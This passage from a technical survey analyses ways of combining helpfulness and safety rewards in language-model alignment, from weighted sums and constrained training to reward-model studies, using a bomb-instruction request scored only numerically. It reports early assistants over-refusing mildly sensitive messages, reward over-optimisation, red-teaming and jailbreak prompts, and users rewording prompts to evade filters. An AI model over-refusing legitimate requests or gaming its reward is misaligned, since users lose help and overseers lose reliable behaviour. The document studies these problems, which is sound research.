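When w crosses 0.9, the best response switches abruptly from complete harmful instructions to a bare refusal. At exactly 0.9, A, B and every lottery between them have the same average reward. The efficient lotteries are therefore optimal, but the sum does not favour any of them over always giving A.

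A KL penalty makes the change gradual. If the starting model gives the three answers equally often, then under the solution from the background section, B is exp((w − 0.9)/β) times as likely as A. The table shows the percentages for A, B and C, rounded to whole numbers.

| KL coefficient | w = 0.8 | w = 0.9 | w = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 36 / 33 / 31 | 34 / 34 / 31 | 33 / 36 / 31 |
| β = 0.1 | 64 / 23 / 13 | 43 / 43 / 15 | 23 / 63 / 14 |
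| β = 0.01 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 50 / 50 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |

With β at 0.001, the value Anthropic's researchers used in 2022, raising w from 0.895 to 0.905 would increase the refusal's share of responses from under 1% to over 99%. Real training would not follow the formula so exactly, but small changes in the weight near the switching point could still have large effects.

The penalty softens the switch by making the policy less predictable rather than more moderate. At β = 0.1, the policy gives the full harmful answer 43% of the time when w = 0.9, and it gives the partial answer at most 15% of the time at any w. The partial answer, C, can be common if the starting model prefers it. If the starting probabilities are 90% for C and 5% each for A and B, C still has a probability of 76% at β = 0.1 and w = 0.9, but it almost disappears when β falls to 0.01. In that case C depends on both the starting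 model and a strong penalty, because the reward favors another answer.

### When average scores are not enough

A policy that gives A one time in three is safer than C on average, but a user with bad intentions who sends the request five times has an 87% chance of getting the full instructions at least once. For this kind of harm, a developer may sensibly prefer a policy that always gives the partial answer.

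*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) distinguishes two ways of judging a policy that correspond to this disagreement. One applies a utility function to the policy's average scores, and the other applies it to each outcome and then averages the results. The two always agree when the utility function is a weighted sum. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) notes that in this case, under either method, it is enough to consider the policies that are optimal for some choice of weights.

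For other functions, applying the rule to each response and applying it to averages can favor different choices. Suppose the developer judges a response by the lower of its helpfulness and safety scores, which is 0 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.4 for C. If the rule applies to each response, always giving C is best. A lottery that gives A 47% of the time and B otherwise averages 0.53 on both helpfulness and safety, so it beats C if the rule applies to averages. But the lower score of each response in the lottery is only 0 or 0.1, and these lower scores average about 0.05.

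Convexity therefore removes the objection to weighted sums only if the developer accepts randomisation and cares about average scores. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) reached a similar conclusion for planning and reinforcement learning in general. It found that the full set of efficient policies is needed only when the user's utility is not a weighted sum and the policy must be deterministic, always acting the same way in the same situation. Otherwise, the policies that are optimal for some weighting are enough, though it may be necessary to choose between them at random.

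Their example of the exception is a mining company with three sites. One yields only the first mineral, another yields only the second, and the third yields both but less in total. The owner may prefer the third site to satisfy clients with different needs, yet there may be no pair of prices at which it earns the most. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives a similar example with a single choice among several options, where maximising weighted sums does not find every efficient option. Vamplew and colleagues used the same limit to argue against single-number rewards. The standard term for the problem is a non-convex Pareto front, where the front is the set of efficient score pairs.

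Roijers and colleagues also question whether lotteries are always acceptable. They say that flipping a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate, even if the average outcome is good. A similar objection applies to an assistant that answers medical questions, since two patients with the same question could get different advice. Language models normally sample their responses, but a developer can make the policy deterministic by setting the model to always give its most probable response. On the risky request, the model would then give A or B, depending on w, unless the starting model strongly favoured C.

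Roijers and colleagues describe a formula, the Tchebycheff function, that can select any efficient option. It scores an option mainly by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. If the ideal is 1 on both scores and the weights are equal, the largest shortfall is 1.0 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.6 for C, so C wins. However, many standard reinforcement-learning methods require the rewards from successive steps to add up to the value of the whole sequence, and with this function they no longer do.

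### Compensation between scores

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one score makes up for a loss on another. A response that is less safe than its rival by d still has a higher reward if it is more helpful by more than w × d. With w = 2, the refusal B has a reward of 2.1, so a completely unsafe response would need a helpfulness score above 2.1 to beat it. That is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1, but scores from a typical reward model have no fixed maximum, so for any finite weight, some helpfulness score is high enough to outweigh a severe violation. Over-optimisation makes such scores more likely.

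Limiting both scores to the range from 0 to 1 solves part of the problem. If w is above 1, a response with a safety score of 0 then always loses to one with a safety score of 1, regardless of how helpful each is. But a response with a minor violation can still win. For example, one that scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety beats the refusal for every w below 9.

A developer could raise w until even answers with minor violations scored below safe ones, but the same weight would also apply to harmless questions. In the harmless example from the previous section, the full answer had scores of (1.0, 0.99), and a less helpful partial answer had (0.4, 1.0). The full answer has the higher reward for every w below 60. If the safety model mistakenly gave the full answer a safety score of 0.95, it would have the higher reward only for w below 12. A developer who had set w at 15 to prevent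 minor violations would then get an assistant that also gave less helpful answers to harmless questions.

A very large weight on safety can have the same effect as a strict priority for safety if the policy chooses from a short list of answers with clearly different safety scores. When those scores can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, no finite weight is large enough for every case. Two alternatives are to multiply the scores or to set a limit on one of them. Both restrict how much a high score on one reward can make up for a low score on another.

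### One weight for every request

Each request has its own switching point between a full answer and a refusal:

w* = (helpfulness of the full answer − helpfulness of the refusal) / (safety of the refusal − safety of the full answer)

The full answer has the higher reward when the weight is below the switching point w*, and the refusal does when the weight is above it. A single weight can select the right response to every request only if every request that the assistant should refuse has a lower switching point than every request that it should answer.

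Suppose a nurse asks for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller. The information could help someone take an overdose, so the full answer has scores of (1.0, 0.5). Another user asks for a convincing false rumour about a neighbour, and the full answer has scores of (1.0, 0.6) because a rumour is less serious than an overdose. Refusing has scores of (0.1, 1.0) in both cases. The assistant answers the nurse only if w is below the switching point of 1.8, and refuses to write the rumour only if w is above the switching point of 2.25, so no single weight does both.

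Both safety scores are reasonable here, and the conflict comes from the fixed weight. Both answers score 1.0 for helpfulness because they fully do what the user asked, but a correct dose is worth far more than a well-written rumour. A developer could let the weight depend on the request, or train the helpfulness model to take account of how much an answer is worth. On requests like the one about cleaning products, where one answer is best on both scores, any positive weights select that answer.

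Average scores can hide these switches. When thousands of requests have different switching points, raising w turns full answers into refusals a few at a time, so a plot of average helpfulness against average safety may look smooth even though the assistant can jump from a full answer to a refusal on each request.

### Choosing weights before training

The developer must fix the weights before training and can see their effects only afterwards. Roijers and colleagues describe two situations in which this is a problem. In the first, the right weights are not yet known. A transport planner might balance passengers' time against pollution and have to pay for pollution credits whose price changes daily. The planner does better to prepare a plan for every possible price in advance and select one each morning. In the second, nobody can state the weights at all, for example when a new train line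 would spoil a beautiful view. People find it easier to choose among real alternatives than to put numbers on imaginary trade-offs, so the planner should compute several good policies and let people choose one.

In *The weighted sum method for multi-objective optimization*, Marler and Arora likewise found fundamental deficiencies in using weights to state preferences in advance. For an assistant, the equivalent of the planner's method is to train several policies with different weights and compare their behaviour, which requires a training run for each.

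The engineering textbook chapter *Multiobjective Optimization* warns that evenly spaced weights produce unevenly spaced results, and that it is not apparent which weights would spread the results evenly. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) examines the method's failings as a way of mapping the efficient set. On the risky request, nine policies trained without a KL penalty at w = 0, 0.1, ..., 0.8 would all give answer A. A developer who tests only a few weights may therefore miss useful policies that other weights would produce.

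### The dispute in multi-task learning

In 2022 and 2023, researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several prediction tasks at once, debated whether weighted sums were good enough. The usual method was to minimise the sum of the tasks' errors. Several groups had proposed specialised optimisers that compute a separate gradient for each task. A task's gradient is the direction of parameter change that alters its error fastest. PCGrad, for example, removes the part of each task's gradient that conflicts with another's, and MGDA searches for a step that reduces every task's error.

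Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, tested these optimisers against a plain sum with every weight set to 1. They used a reinforcement-learning benchmark and image tasks, including a two-task digit-recognition problem and CelebA, which has 40 labels to predict for each picture. No specialised optimiser consistently beat the plain sum. Any differences were either not statistically significant or disappeared when the plain sum had standard safeguards against overfitting, such as stopping training early. The plain sum also took less computation because it needed one gradient calculation per step instead of one per task. Kurin and colleagues suggested that many of the specialised optimisers work partly by reducing overfitting.

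In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) replied by showing that, in linear networks, a weighted sum cannot always select every efficient combination of task errors. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, every task can reach its lowest possible error at the same time, so every efficient combination is optimal for some weights. With fewer units, the tasks must share limited capacity, and the attainable results form several curved surfaces. A balanced solution can lie in a valley where two surfaces meet, and no weighted sum selects it.

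They worked out exactly when weighted sums can reach every efficient point in two cases: when the shared layer has one unit, and when it has one unit fewer than the number of tasks. In the one-unit case, weighted sums can reach every efficient point if we can reverse the signs of some tasks' best predictions so that no two tasks' predictions are negatively correlated. Under mild assumptions, this condition is also necessary. For randomly drawn tasks, the chance of meeting it shrinks exponentially as the number of tasks grows.

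Hu and colleagues also trained a network to predict the forces on three joints of a robot arm, using 100,000 random weightings. The solutions clustered where the network did well on one or two tasks, while two versions of MGDA found more balanced solutions. Hu and colleagues did not claim to refute the experiments that favoured weighted sums, and they called for a theory to explain those results.

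Neither side's findings transfer directly to helpfulness and safety. With two tasks, Hu and colleagues' condition always holds, because reversing the sign of one prediction removes any negative correlation. Their linear model therefore gives no reason to expect a gap when a developer combines two objectives, though adding a third, such as honesty, could create one. The favourable experiments involved tasks that a large enough network can do well at the same time, but on the risky request, no amount of capacity would make complete bomb instructions safe.

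Hu and colleagues' remedy was to choose at random between two trained networks, which makes the attainable set convex again. For an assistant, this could mean choosing randomly between a permissive model and one that refuses, so a user could still get the harmful answer by asking repeatedly. More recently, *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (Frommann, 2026) compared weighted sums with three other formulas on problems with two objectives. One criterion was whether each formula can reach efficient options that no weighted sum selects.

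## Theory: constraints, products and thresholds in place of a sum

No weighted sum gives the partial answer C the highest reward on the risky request, but other simple rules do. If the developer multiplies the two scores, the full harmful answer A gets 0, the refusal B gets 0.1 and C gets 0.22. OpenAI's safe-completion training multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score. A developer can also reject every answer whose safety score is below a threshold of 0.5 and reward the rest for helpfulness alone. This excludes A, and C then gets a higher reward than B (0.4 compared with 0.1). Meta used a threshold on safety scores when it trained Llama 2.

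Applying the floor to the policy's average safety gives a very different result. Suppose the average must be at least 0.55. A policy that always gives C meets this floor, with an average helpfulness of 0.4. A policy that gives A 45% of the time and B 55% of the time also meets it, with an average helpfulness of 0.505. The rule therefore ranks the second policy higher, although it gives the full harmful answer almost half the time. Safe RLHF and many later methods limit averages, and several of the proposals below try to fix the problems this causes.

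### Products and floors on single answers

When the reward is the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, extra helpfulness raises the reward more for safer answers. Another 0.1 of helpfulness adds 0.1 to the reward of a completely safe answer and nothing to the reward of a completely unsafe one. A product therefore gives bomb instructions zero reward whether they work or are garbled, while a weighted sum gives the working ones a higher reward.

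The product also works for the harmless question, where a large safety weight caused trouble. The full answer has a product of 0.99, compared with 0.4 for the partial answer. If the safety model mistakenly lowers the full answer's safety score to 0.95, the full answer still scores much higher.

But multiplication requires scores with a meaningful zero. If we add 1 to every score in the example, the products become 2.0 for A, 2.2 for B and 2.17 for C, so B, the refusal, wins. The zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward model is arbitrary, so the developer can't determine from the comparison data which version is right. Negative scores are a worse problem, because two of them multiply to a positive product (−2 times −3 is 6). A floor also depends on the zero point, and a floor of 0.5 rejects a safety score of 0.49 but treats 0.51 the same as 1.0.

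Neither rule solves the problem of the nurse and the false rumour. In that example, both refusals had the same scores. Any fixed rule that rewards higher scores and ranks answering the nurse above refusing must also rank writing the rumour above refusing, because the rumour scores the same on helpfulness as the answer to the nurse and higher on safety. The developer needs better scores or a rule that varies with the request.

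### Training under a limit

Constrained training starts from a requirement on average safety. In the notation of the earlier sections, the problem is to

maximise average h − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

subject to: average s ≥ 0.55

Gradient training can't handle the second line directly, so the developer moves it into the objective with a multiplier λ, which is never negative:

L(π, λ) = average h − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) + λ × (average s − 0.55)

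Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, describe a general procedure that covers most of the published methods:

1. Hold λ fixed and train the policy on the reward h + λs, with the usual KL penalty.
2. Sample responses from the policy and measure their average safety.
3. Replace λ with λ + α × (0.55 − average safety), or with zero if the result is negative. Here α is a step size.
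4. Repeat.

If the policy is too unsafe, λ rises and the next round of training puts more weight on safety. If the policy is safer than it needs to be, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. Methods differ mainly in how much they train the policy before setting λ. Safe RLHF makes only a few policy updates before each change in λ. Others train the policy almost to its optimum every time, which takes a lot of compute, and a third group calculates λ from a formula before training the policy.

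Published methods usually replace the safety score with a cost, which is higher for more harmful responses, and require the average cost to be at most zero. To make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe responses, Safe RLHF had its labellers also mark each response as safe or unsafe. As Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, the cost model treats each label as a comparison with an imaginary response whose cost is zero. Fitting the labels therefore pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

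### Why the solution is a weighted sum

For any fixed λ, the policy that maximises L also maximises the ordinary weighted sum h + λs, since the term −0.55λ is the same for every policy. The formula from the background section gives this policy, π_λ, with h + λs as the reward. Raising λ raises the average safety of π_λ at a rate equal to the variance of s divided by β, which is the covariance rule with safety as the quantity rewarded. If π_λ breaks the limit at λ = 0, and some other policy has average safety above 0.55, then some value λ* brings the average safety of π_λ to exactly 0.55.

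That policy solves the constrained problem. For any other policy that meets the limit, the extra term in L is positive or zero, so the policy's helpfulness minus its KL penalty is at most its L. Its L can't be higher than that of π_λ*, which maximises L. For π_λ* the extra term is zero, so its L equals its helpfulness minus its KL penalty, and no other policy that meets the limit can exceed that value.

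Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use this result to find the weight without any training. They sample responses from the starting model on a small set of prompts and use the formula to estimate the average cost that any λ would produce. Because the cost can only fall as λ rises, a binary search finds the right value. They then choose among sampled responses using the helpfulness score minus λ times the cost. In their tests this improved the balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. The most effective version picked the best of several complete responses, and it came close to methods that retrain the model.

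If the starting model gives A, B and C equally often and β is 0.1, the limit of 0.55 requires λ = 0.92. The policy then gives A 38% of the time, B 47% and C 15%. A developer who had trained on the fixed sum h + 0.92s would have got the same policy. The dispute between constraints and fixed sums is therefore partly about whether the developer should choose the weight before training or an algorithm should find it during training by measuring safety. The algorithm has a practical advantage because the right weight changes with the training setup. With β = 1, for example, it is 1.10. Developers may also find it easier to say how much harm they will accept than to choose a weight. But a limit on average safety is no better than a sum at producing answer C.

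Without a KL penalty, the two approaches differ in one respect. At the right weight, 0.9, A, B and every lottery between them have the same reward, whereas the constraint selects only the lottery of 45% A and 55% B. This matters for the reward hypothesis, the claim that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. Whatever rewards we attach to the three answers, a lottery between A and B has a lower average reward than the better of the two, unless their rewards are equal. So if the 45/55 lottery were optimal, always giving A would be optimal too, even though it violates the constraint. No reward for single answers therefore has the constrained solution as its only optimum.

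The objection is weak in ordinary RLHF, where the KL penalty gives the weighted sum a single best policy. With the right weight, that policy is the constrained solution. The penalty has this effect because it depends on the policy's probabilities as well as on the answer, so the full objective no longer gives each answer a fixed reward. The objection also doesn't apply to a limit on every individual answer, because a weighted sum can express that limit as a large enough penalty on forbidden answers.

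### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

Peng and colleagues call the main weakness of average limits "safety compensation". In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though its second answer is unsafe. Suppose, as earlier, that one request in twenty is risky and the rest are harmless questions with full answers that score 0.99 for safety. An assistant that gives the full harmful answer to every risky request still has an average safety of 0.94, so it would pass if a developer required an average of 0.9.

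Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), charges only for unsafe answers and gives no credit for extra safety:

R = helpfulness − λ × max(cost, 0)

We can define the cost in the three-answer example as 0.5 − s, so that answers with a safety score s below 0.5 count as unsafe. The reward is then 1 − 0.5λ for A, 0.1 for B and 0.4 for C, so C has the highest reward once λ exceeds 1.2. A weighted sum could never rank C first because it rewards the refusal for safety beyond what the developer required.

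RePO trains on safe responses for helpfulness alone and on unsafe ones for a mixture of helpfulness and cost. After each batch, λ increases by an amount proportional to the average of max(cost, 0), up to a fixed maximum. It never falls, so extra safety on some prompts can't offset harm on others. Peng and colleagues point out that λ is therefore not a multiplier in the earlier sense. The duality argument requires a policy that stays strictly below the limit, and often no policy can do so when the limit applies to every possible answer.

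In one experiment, Peng and colleagues started with a model that already met the average limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Training under the average limit did not make it safer, while training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses. They also compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, which applies direct preference optimisation to the two objectives one after the other. The table shows the percentage of responses that GPT-4 judged safe.

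| Model | Before safety training | Safe RLHF | SACPO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 23.7 | 51.2 | 59.5 | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 22.0 | 45.9 | 25.0 | 68.6 |

The cost model used in training rated 96% of RePO's Alpaca responses safe, a higher share than GPT-4 did. GPT-4's figure is more informative because RePO did not train against GPT-4's ratings. By that figure, over a quarter of the responses were still unsafe, although RePO aims to make every response safe. The penalty can act only on harm that the cost model detects. The reward model's helpfulness scores rose slightly with RePO on both models and fell with Safe RLHF.

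### Limits that allow for sampling error

A policy can also meet a limit on the sampled prompts by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. It sets aside some prompts for a final test and trains on the others under a deliberately strict limit:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

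Here τ is the limit, and K is larger when the samples are small or the developer wants more confidence. After training, the algorithm measures the cost of the policy's responses to the reserved prompts and uses a t-test to calculate an upper bound on the true average cost. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the earlier model.

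Suppose the limit is zero, the average cost on 400 reserved prompts is −0.3 and the standard deviation is 4. The 90% upper confidence bound is about −0.04, so the policy passes. With the same average and standard deviation on 100 prompts, the bound is about 0.22, and the policy fails. An unsafe policy can pass only if the bound falls below the true average, which happens at most 10% of the time. This guarantee assumes that the sample average is roughly normally distributed and that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may change their wording to evade detection.

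HC-RLHF does not prevent safety compensation, because its limit still applies to the average. Its zero point also may not separate safe responses from unsafe ones, because Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safe and unsafe labels that Safe RLHF uses. A certified average below zero therefore does not by itself mean that the typical response is safe.

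In 30 trials with a small model and a permitted failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a policy that broke the limit. However, every candidate passed the final test, so there was no bad policy for the test to reject. In another experiment, with one run at each of five limits from 0 to −12, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts and rated HC-RLHF's as more harmless for 46 prompts and Safe RLHF's for 29. For helpfulness, it favored HC-RLHF on 55 and Safe RLHF on 30. HC-RLHF trains under a stricter limit, which may explain its better safety scores more than the statistical test does.

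### When the multiplier overshoots

The alternating updates can fail to settle. Let x be the amount by which average safety exceeds the limit, and y the amount by which λ exceeds its correct value. While λ is too high, safety rises, and while safety is above the limit, λ falls. In the simplest version, each round changes the two quantities to

x′ = x + αy

y′ = y − αx

Squaring and adding gives x′² + y′² = (1 + α²)(x² + y²), so the distance from the solution grows every round, by about 17% when α is 0.6. Safety and the multiplier swing above and below their targets in widening cycles. Li and colleagues note that standard theory guarantees only that the average over all rounds approaches the solution. But developers deploy the last policy, which may come from a bad point in the cycle.

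A KL penalty reduces the swings but may not stop them. Li and colleagues show this with a policy that chooses between two responses, the more useful of which may appear at most 30% of the time. The starting policy already gives that response exactly 30% of the time, which is the best solution. With a small KL penalty and step sizes of 0.6, standard training still moved the policy away from this solution and never settled on it.

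Their remedy is to update each quantity using a prediction of where the other is heading. In their language-model experiment, the update to λ uses 2g − g₀, where g is the latest signal for changing λ and g₀ is the previous one. Suppose the safety shortfall was 0.2 in the last round and is 0.1 now. The standard method keeps raising λ in proportion to 0.1. The optimistic method uses 2 × 0.1 − 0.2 = 0 and leaves λ unchanged, because the shortfall is already shrinking. Li and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to the constrained solution if training can set every response's probability freely. For a neural network, they prove that it ends up near the solution, at a distance that depends on the errors in each update.

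They tested the method by training Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. The optimistic version met the safety limit and scored higher than standard training on both helpfulness and safety. But they deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make standard training unstable, so we can't tell from this experiment how often the problem arises at ordinary settings.

### A penalty large enough to enforce the limit

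Another way to avoid the cycles is to stop adjusting the multiplier. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, train on

average helpfulness − λ × max(average cost − d, 0)

where d is the limit and λ is a fixed number. They prove that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. The reasoning is short when helpfulness runs from 0 to 1. Some policy meets the limit and pays no penalty. The best policy must do at least as well, so its penalty can't be larger than the helpfulness it gains by breaking the limit, which is at most 1. If it breaks the limit by v, then λv ≤ 1. With λ = 20, the excess is at most 0.05.

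The rectified penalty brings back a fixed weight, but the developer doesn't have to choose it precisely. In the three-answer example without a KL penalty, any λ above 0.9 gives an average safety of exactly 0.55, with the lottery of 45% A and 55% B. At λ = 5, a policy trained on a plain weighted sum would always refuse, but the rectified penalty still gives the lottery because it switches off once the policy meets the limit.

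Pandit and colleagues apply max(·, 0) to the average cost, so safe answers can still compensate for harmful ones, as in the lottery. RePO instead applies it to each answer, but Pandit and colleagues say that limiting every response would make optimisation brittle. In practice, they also chose a moderate λ by trying several values rather than calculating R_max/ε, so the method still needs some tuning.

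Pandit and colleagues argue that Safe RLHF's cost model gets the zero point wrong even with its safety labels. Five responses to a prompt supply five labels but ten comparisons, and the comparisons can push a safe response's cost above zero, which marks it as unsafe, merely because the others are safer. For instance, the model rated advice to call a locksmith as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues instead trained their cost model as a classifier on safe and unsafe labels alone. On 1,172 prompts, human judges gave their assistant a win rate of 59% against Safe RLHF on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness, counting ties as half. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, their assistant gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22, but the new cost model did the scoring. Because the experiments changed both the penalty and the cost model, the results don't show how much the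 fixed penalty contributed.

### A sum that works like a logical AND

It is also possible to keep the sum and change the scores before adding them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start by asking what training should aim for. They call a response good if a labeller would prefer it to a chosen reference response. If r is its score and r_ref the score of the reference, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability that it is good:

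p = σ(r − r_ref)

A natural goal is to produce the responses that the starting model would give if we kept only the good ones. By Bayes' rule, each response's probability should then be proportional to π₀ × p. Raising p to the power 1/β lets the developer control how strongly training favours good responses. KL-penalised training on a reward u gives probabilities proportional to π₀ × exp(u/β). The two match when

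u = log p = log σ(r − r_ref)

With separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the goal is to keep responses that are good on both. If the two judgements are independent once we know the prompt and the response, the probability of passing both is the product of the separate probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum:

u = log σ(r_h − r_h,ref) + log σ(r_s − r_s,ref)

Adding transformed scores therefore amounts to multiplying probabilities. If we read the scores of A, B and C as probabilities of being good, this is the product rule from the start of the section. With equal starting probabilities and β = 1, the policy gives C 69% of the time, B 31% and A never. At β = 0.1, it gives C more than 99.9% of the time. Unlike the simple product, this version doesn't depend on an arbitrary zero, because subtracting the reference score cancels any constant the developer adds.

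Because log σ is never above zero, the transformation limits how much a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. An answer as helpful as the reference has a transformed helpfulness score of −0.69, so greater helpfulness can add at most 0.69, while there is no limit to how much a very low safety score can subtract. Wang and colleagues compare a response that has a 90% chance of being good on each measure with one that has chances of 45% and 99%. Both responses have the same total raw score, so training on the plain sum would favour neither. Training on the transformed scores with β = 1 multiplies the balanced response's probability relative to the other by 1.8.

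The independence assumption fails if labellers already mark dangerous answers down as unhelpful, because the two scores then partly measure the same thing and multiplying them counts the danger twice. The transformed sum has no weights, but the developer must still choose the references. A higher reference for helpfulness makes training concentrate more on helpfulness.

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and compared their transformed sum with weighted sums at nine settings from 0.1 to 0.9. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum won more often than the best weighted sum at every level of KL divergence. The advantage at low divergence probably comes from requiring both qualities,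 since there was little over-optimisation there. At high divergence, over-optimisation worsened the plain sum's results and the gap widened. The definition of a win favours a method designed to satisfy both criteria, and beating a median is a much weaker standard than avoiding harmful compliance.

### Strict priority

The strictest alternative is a lexicographic ordering, which ranks answers by safety and uses helpfulness only to break ties. On the risky request, it selects the refusal. On the harmless question, it selects the partial answer, which scores 1.0 on safety, over the full answer, which is far more helpful but scores 0.99. Learned scores almost never tie exactly, so in practice a lexicographic ordering amounts to training on safety alone.

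A developer can avoid this by treating all answers above a floor as equally safe. With a floor of 0.5, B and C tie on safety, and C is chosen because it is more helpful. This is the earlier floor on single answers with an added rule that the safest answer is chosen when none reaches the floor.

When criteria are simple yes-or-no checks, a weighted sum can express strict priority. *EvoIdeator* (2026) uses priority ordering to train a model that proposes scientific ideas, with five primary criteria, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones, such as writing quality. Giving 5 points for each primary criterion and 1 for each secondary one would ensure that no combination of secondary successes could outweigh a primary failure. Instead, the reward counts only primary criteria once a proposal meets at least four of them, and otherwise counts all nine criteria equally. A proposal that meets three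 primary and all four secondary criteria therefore gets 7 points, while one that meets all five primary criteria gets 5. In an assistant with safety as the primary objective, the same mistake would reward some less safe answers above safer ones. *EvoIdeator*'s trained model did better than its base model on most criteria, but it also learned from written criticism, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of the ordering.

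## Reward-model studies: one scorer for both objectives, or two

Before combining scores, a developer has to decide whether to train one reward model for both helpfulness and safety or a separate one for each. Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2. The labellers for Safe RLHF agreed with one another more often when they judged the two qualities separately. Anthropic's experiments with a single model for both date from 2022, but they tested mixing the two objectives at model sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

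### One model for two kinds of comparison

Bai and colleagues ran most of their experiments on about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. The harmlessness comparisons came from red-teaming, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers. To isolate the effect of the mix of the two types, they fixed the total at 42,000 comparisons and raised the harmlessness share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

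Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons or only on harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance on the other kind. A helpfulness score unrelated to harm would have picked the less harmful response about half the time, so a result far below half means the model usually scored the more harmful response higher. This is the negative covariance from the theory sections, measured on conversations in which people were trying to elicit harmful responses.

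Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons did well on both, and larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. Larger models were also less sensitive to the weights in the training loss. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight on harmlessness errors from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest. Average accuracy on the two was higher with a harmlessness weight of 2 or 3 than with equal weights, probably because the data contained fewer harmlessness comparisons.

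They suggested that a mixed model first identifies the kind of conversation and then scores the response accordingly. Another of their experiments makes this plausible. Without using any red-teaming examples, they built a measure of how far a prompt's internal representation lay from those of the helpfulness prompts. In the largest model, a red-teaming prompt lay further away than a helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time. If mixed models do work this way, they would be weakest on dangerous requests that read like ordinary ones.

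### What the policies did

The trained policies differed as these accuracies suggest. Crowdworkers found it far easier to get harmful answers from policies trained on helpfulness alone than from policies trained on both. *Constitutional AI* likewise describes the mixed policy as significantly more harmless. The mixed policy lost some helpfulness, and crowdworkers who judged only helpfulness preferred the helpfulness-only policy. The order reversed when crowdworkers compared each policy's answers with those of professional writers. They preferred the mixed policy's answer to the writer's 56% of the time, and the helpfulness-only policy's answer 51% of the time. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the writers' prompts, which differed from the crowdworkers' usual conversations.

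This is early evidence that rewarding harmlessness reduces harmful compliance, but the experiment changed the training prompts as well as the reward. Bai and colleagues took the prompts from the comparison data, so the mixed policy was also trained on red-teaming prompts, which may explain some of its advantage.

Training on both objectives could also cause over-refusal. At an earlier stage of the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, for example recommending therapy to a user who expressed slight displeasure. Their scores on red-teaming prompts had reached the top of the range in the comparison data, while their scores on helpfulness prompts could still rise. Refusing is easy to learn because the policy only has to recognise a harmful request.

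Anthropic's data collection made this worse. Crowdworkers chose the more harmful response and the conversation continued from there, so beyond the first turn the data rarely contained a good reply to a dangerous request. Bai and colleagues wanted the assistant to explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, but it mostly learned what to avoid. They partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. The share of helpfulness prompts therefore acts as another weight, even when the reward model stays the same.

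### Interference in small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova used the public version of Anthropic's comparisons to study mixing in much smaller models. They started from three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, two families of language models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They trained each model separately on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons, and both. With three random seeds per setting, this made 54 reward models.

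They then tested the reward models on public benchmarks, where a model is correct if it scores the better response highest. The table shows average accuracy (%) on six RewardBench tests, each with two responses per prompt.

| Test | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval, hard) | 95.6 | 15.9 | 94.2 |
| Instructions where the worse answer looks better (LLMBar, manual) | 20.7 | 65.5 | 20.9 |
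| Dangerous requests to refuse | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |
| Offensive requests to refuse | 18.7 | 99.0 | 87.0 |
| XSTest prompts to refuse | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
| XSTest prompts to answer | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |

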